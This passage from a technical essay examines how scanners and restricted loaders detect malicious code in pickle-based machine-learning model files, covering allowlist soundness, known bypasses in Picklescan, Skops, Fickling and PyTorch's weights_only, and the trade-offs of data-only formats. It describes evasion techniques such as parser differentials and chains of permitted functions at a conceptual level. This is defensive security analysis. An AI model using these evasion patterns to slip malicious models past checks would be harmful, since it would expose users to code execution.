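A scanner can avoid the theorems by not asking whether a file is harmful. It can ask instead whether the file imports and calls only functions on a list of harmless ones. Since a pickle has no branches, one pass through the opcodes is enough:

1. The scanner emulates the opcodes in order and keeps track of the stack and the memo, without importing or calling anything.
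2. At each import, it looks up the name and rejects the file if the name is not on the list.
3. If it can't work out the name, for example because a call produced it, it also rejects the file.
4. At each call, it checks that the file may call that function. At each alteration, it checks that the file itself created the object being altered.
5. If it meets anything it can't parse, it rejects the file.
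6. It passes the file only if it reaches the end without a rejection.

This procedure always finishes, and Rice's theorem does not apply because the question is about the instructions in the file, not their effects. Checking imports as well as calls matters because a payload can run after loading, through a reference to a harmful function left inside the model. A file that never imports a harmful function can't leave such a reference.

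Bergstra and Ponse (2004) responded to Cohen in a similar way in *A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result*. They replaced the question of whether a program is a virus with a narrower one, which they called "risk assessment of security hazards", and showed that a procedure can answer it for a large class of program behaviours.

A scanner that allows only listed functions also rejects harmless models that need an unlisted one. The theorems imply that a sound scanner must reject some harmless files if the files can contain arbitrary code, but they don't determine how many, which depends on the models people share. PyTorch's `weights_only` list rejected 1.8% of popular text-generation models in one study and 37.7% of a more varied collection in another.

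Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, expected systems with such cautious, imprecise rules to drift towards "isolationism", in which nobody shares anything, because each unnecessary refusal makes a system less useful for sharing. Model developers have mostly kept sharing instead. When a check rejects a harmless model, a library's developers may switch the check off, as Flair's did, so an overly strict check can leave users without its protection.

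PickleBall guarantees that its loader never lets a pickle call a function outside the list of permitted calls, but its guarantee about the list itself is weaker. The list contains everything an ordinary model of the given class needs, provided that the analysis correctly identified the types in the library's code. The analysis can't always do this, and Kellas and colleagues describe the resulting lists as "unsound and incomplete". A list may omit functions that a model needs or include ones that it doesn't.

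A function that a model needs can also be misused. In the PickleBall paper's example, the permitted function, which the model needs, reads weights from a file named in the pickle. An attacker could name a different file. Whether this does any damage depends on how carefully the function handles what it reads.

### The conditions for soundness

A static allowlist scanner is sound only under four conditions:

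- The scanner reads the same instructions that the loader will execute.
- Every listed function is harmless with any arguments, and in combination with the others.
- Each name refers to the same code on the user's machine as it did when someone approved it.
- Whoever runs the scanner treats a failed scan as a rejection.

All four have failed in practice.

Picklescan stopped at a wrong ZIP checksum that PyTorch ignored, and the other loading-path failures had much the same effect. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* describes a less obvious case in Skops. Its feature for generating a model's documentation loaded the model with Skops's usual checks only if the file was a ZIP archive. Otherwise it silently switched to Joblib, which runs pickles without restriction. The file's extension made no difference, so someone who took the file for a Skops model would have relied on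 checks that were not applied. Since version 0.13.0, Skops has required the user's explicit permission before it uses Joblib.

Fickling's developers treated every module in Python's standard library as probably safe. As a result, Fickling's main check for dangerous calls skipped any function from those modules, including ones that send email or open a database file, according to the advisory *GHSA-mhc9-48gj-9gp3*. Keras's developers made a similar mistake when they approved the entire Keras package.

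Harmful combinations of permitted functions are harder to rule out than single harmful functions. Kellas and colleagues compare the remaining danger to a return-to-libc attack, in which an intruder who can't add code to a program strings together functions already in it. They cite Huang and others, who bypassed allowlists in software outside machine learning. Their method worked best where the loader let a file look up nested attributes. Both PickleBall and `weights_only` forbid this, so an attacker has to search the permitted functions by hand.

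A chain that defeats PyTorch's list could exist even though none is known, and testing every combination is not realistic. PickleBall's shortest lists permit 61 functions to be called, which gives 3,721 ordered pairs and about 227,000 ordered triples, before considering arguments. It is better to allow only functions that build new objects from their arguments and affect nothing else. Any sequence of such functions also affects nothing else, so the reviewer can judge them one at a time.

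Even this argument holds only if the functions and the loader work as intended. Exploiting the 2026 memory corruption flaw in `weights_only` required no forbidden function, because the loader did not properly check what permitted opcodes were modifying.

**Each approved name must always refer to the same code.** ShadowPickle's overwritten-module attack broke this condition by having the victim install an altered copy of an approved class. Ordinary library updates can also break it, since developers rewrite functions between versions. Kellas and colleagues generated PickleBall's list for one library, FlagEmbedding, before and after an update. Of all the names on either list, 90% were on both, and the new list still allowed the same test models to load. The change was small, but an approval applies to one version of a function, and a pickle specifies only the name.

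**Failed scans.** Hugging Face broke this condition when it labelled two Skops exploits "Safe" although none of its scanners could read the format.

### Putting the check in the loader

A restricted loader checks each name itself just before fetching the function, so it doesn't have to predict how another program will read the file. The check happens after unpacking, so an unusual archive or compression method makes no difference. The loader can also check a name that results from a call, because it has the finished name by then. If it refuses a name, loading stops, so the system fails closed unless someone has switched the restricted mode off.

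The impossibility results matter less for a loader, which only has to block a forbidden step when it comes up, than for a scanner, which has to predict what a file will do. Evans notes that the theorems do not rule out controlling a program as it runs, and sees no theoretical reason why such control could not be perfect if its designers could define malicious behaviour precisely enough.

Cohen also argued that detecting viruses by their behaviour is impossible, because a detector would have to separate legitimate from illegitimate uses of the same operation. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself, for example, fits the definition of a virus but is doing its normal job. His argument does not rule out a restricted loader, which avoids the problem by refusing the operation whatever its purpose, though it produces false alarms as a result, just as an allowlist scanner does.

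Moving the check into the loader is not enough if the loader checks one value and uses another, which is in effect a parser differential inside a single program. Skops fixed flaws of this kind in version 0.12.0. In one, its loader checked an object's module and class but not the field that determined which of the object's attributes to fetch. In another, it checked a full name, then ignored the first part of that name and looked up the rest in a fixed module.

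### What data-only formats remove

A scanner doesn't have to judge whether a file's functions are safe if the file can't name any. Cohen described the extreme case in 1987, a system whose only operation is to display a file. Its users could share files freely without spreading a virus, because displaying a file never modifies another one. SafeTensors applies much the same idea to weights, since its reader can only copy numbers into memory.

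Protection against malicious files depends on the program that reads the file as well as on the format. Cohen wrote that "information only has meaning in its interpretation". Keras's JSON configurations, for example, name Python objects for the program to create. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* concludes that the more a model file can express, the more an attacker can do with it, whatever the format.

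Programs that read data-only files can still have bugs, but these are easier to deal with than judging code. Developers can test, audit and repair one fixed program once for all files, while a pickle scanner has to assess a new program with every upload. Kellas and colleagues note that independent auditors have examined SafeTensors.

SafeTensors weights are safe to read, but a pickle file in the same repository can still run code. Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 all came out in SafeTensors, but Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of each that added a small pickle file recording the training settings.

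### Whether imperfect scanning does more harm than good

None of the scanners on public hubs meets all four conditions for pickle files, and researchers disagree about how much they are worth.

One view is that scanning executable files gives false assurance. Google's security team told the researchers who reported the Keras flaws that "loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code". If that is right, no blocklist scanner can guarantee that a pickle labelled "Safe" is safe. Pradhan and colleagues call additions to scanners' lists a "soft patch" that treats a symptom. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* warns that scanner labels can create a false sense of security, as antivirus software did, and recommends treating scanners only as a first line of defence.

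The best evidence for this view is that paper's survey, in which 39 of 53 people said they would feel more comfortable loading models from a hub with scanners. Keras's `safe_mode` also had a statistically significant effect on comfort (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁹), although the same researchers had found three ways to bypass it. But the survey measured how comfortable people felt, not whether they load more risky files because a scanner exists.

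The opposing view is that an imperfect filter can still be useful. Cohen held this view even after proving that perfect detection was impossible, and suggested accepting some false alarms and some missed viruses to catch a large number. Cohen observed that no single scheme detects every virus, though each virus can be detected by some scheme, so it makes sense for users to have a variety of defences.

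Picklescan's results on the PickleBall collection support this, although that collection favours scanners. A user who followed Picklescan's warnings would have avoided 79 of the 84 malicious files.

Trust in a scanner can lead users to load more untrusted files, which offsets some of its benefit. For a rough estimate, suppose a scanner catches a share *c* of malicious files, and users avoid everything it flags but load *k* times as many untrusted files because they trust it. Their exposure changes by a factor of *k* × (1 − *c*), so they are better off as long as *k* is less than 1 / (1 − *c*). At picklescan's detection rate on the PickleBall files, users would have to load almost 17 times as many untrusted files to cancel the benefit. ModelScan caught only 12 of the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found on Hugging Face, most of them apparently built to evade scanners. At that rate,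 loading about 41% more untrusted files would cancel the benefit.

A 17-fold increase seems implausible, but a 41% increase does not, particularly at a company that lets staff download pickles only because it has installed a scanner. So false assurance is a serious concern mainly when attackers are trying to evade the scanner, and a minor one when they are careless.

Scanners also make attacks harder, but probably not much harder for an attacker who follows the research. The person who uploaded the imitation Qwen2 model used a loading path that researchers had published the year before, and PickleCloak has automated much of the search for new gadgets. An attacker who finds one can reuse it until somebody reports it. Kellas and colleagues cite a study that found the rate of malicious uploads to Hugging Face rose fivefold in a year. This suggests that scanning has not driven attackers away,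 although some of those uploads may have been researchers' demonstrations, and better detection can also raise the count. None of these figures include attackers who gave up because of a scanner, and nobody has estimated how many there are.
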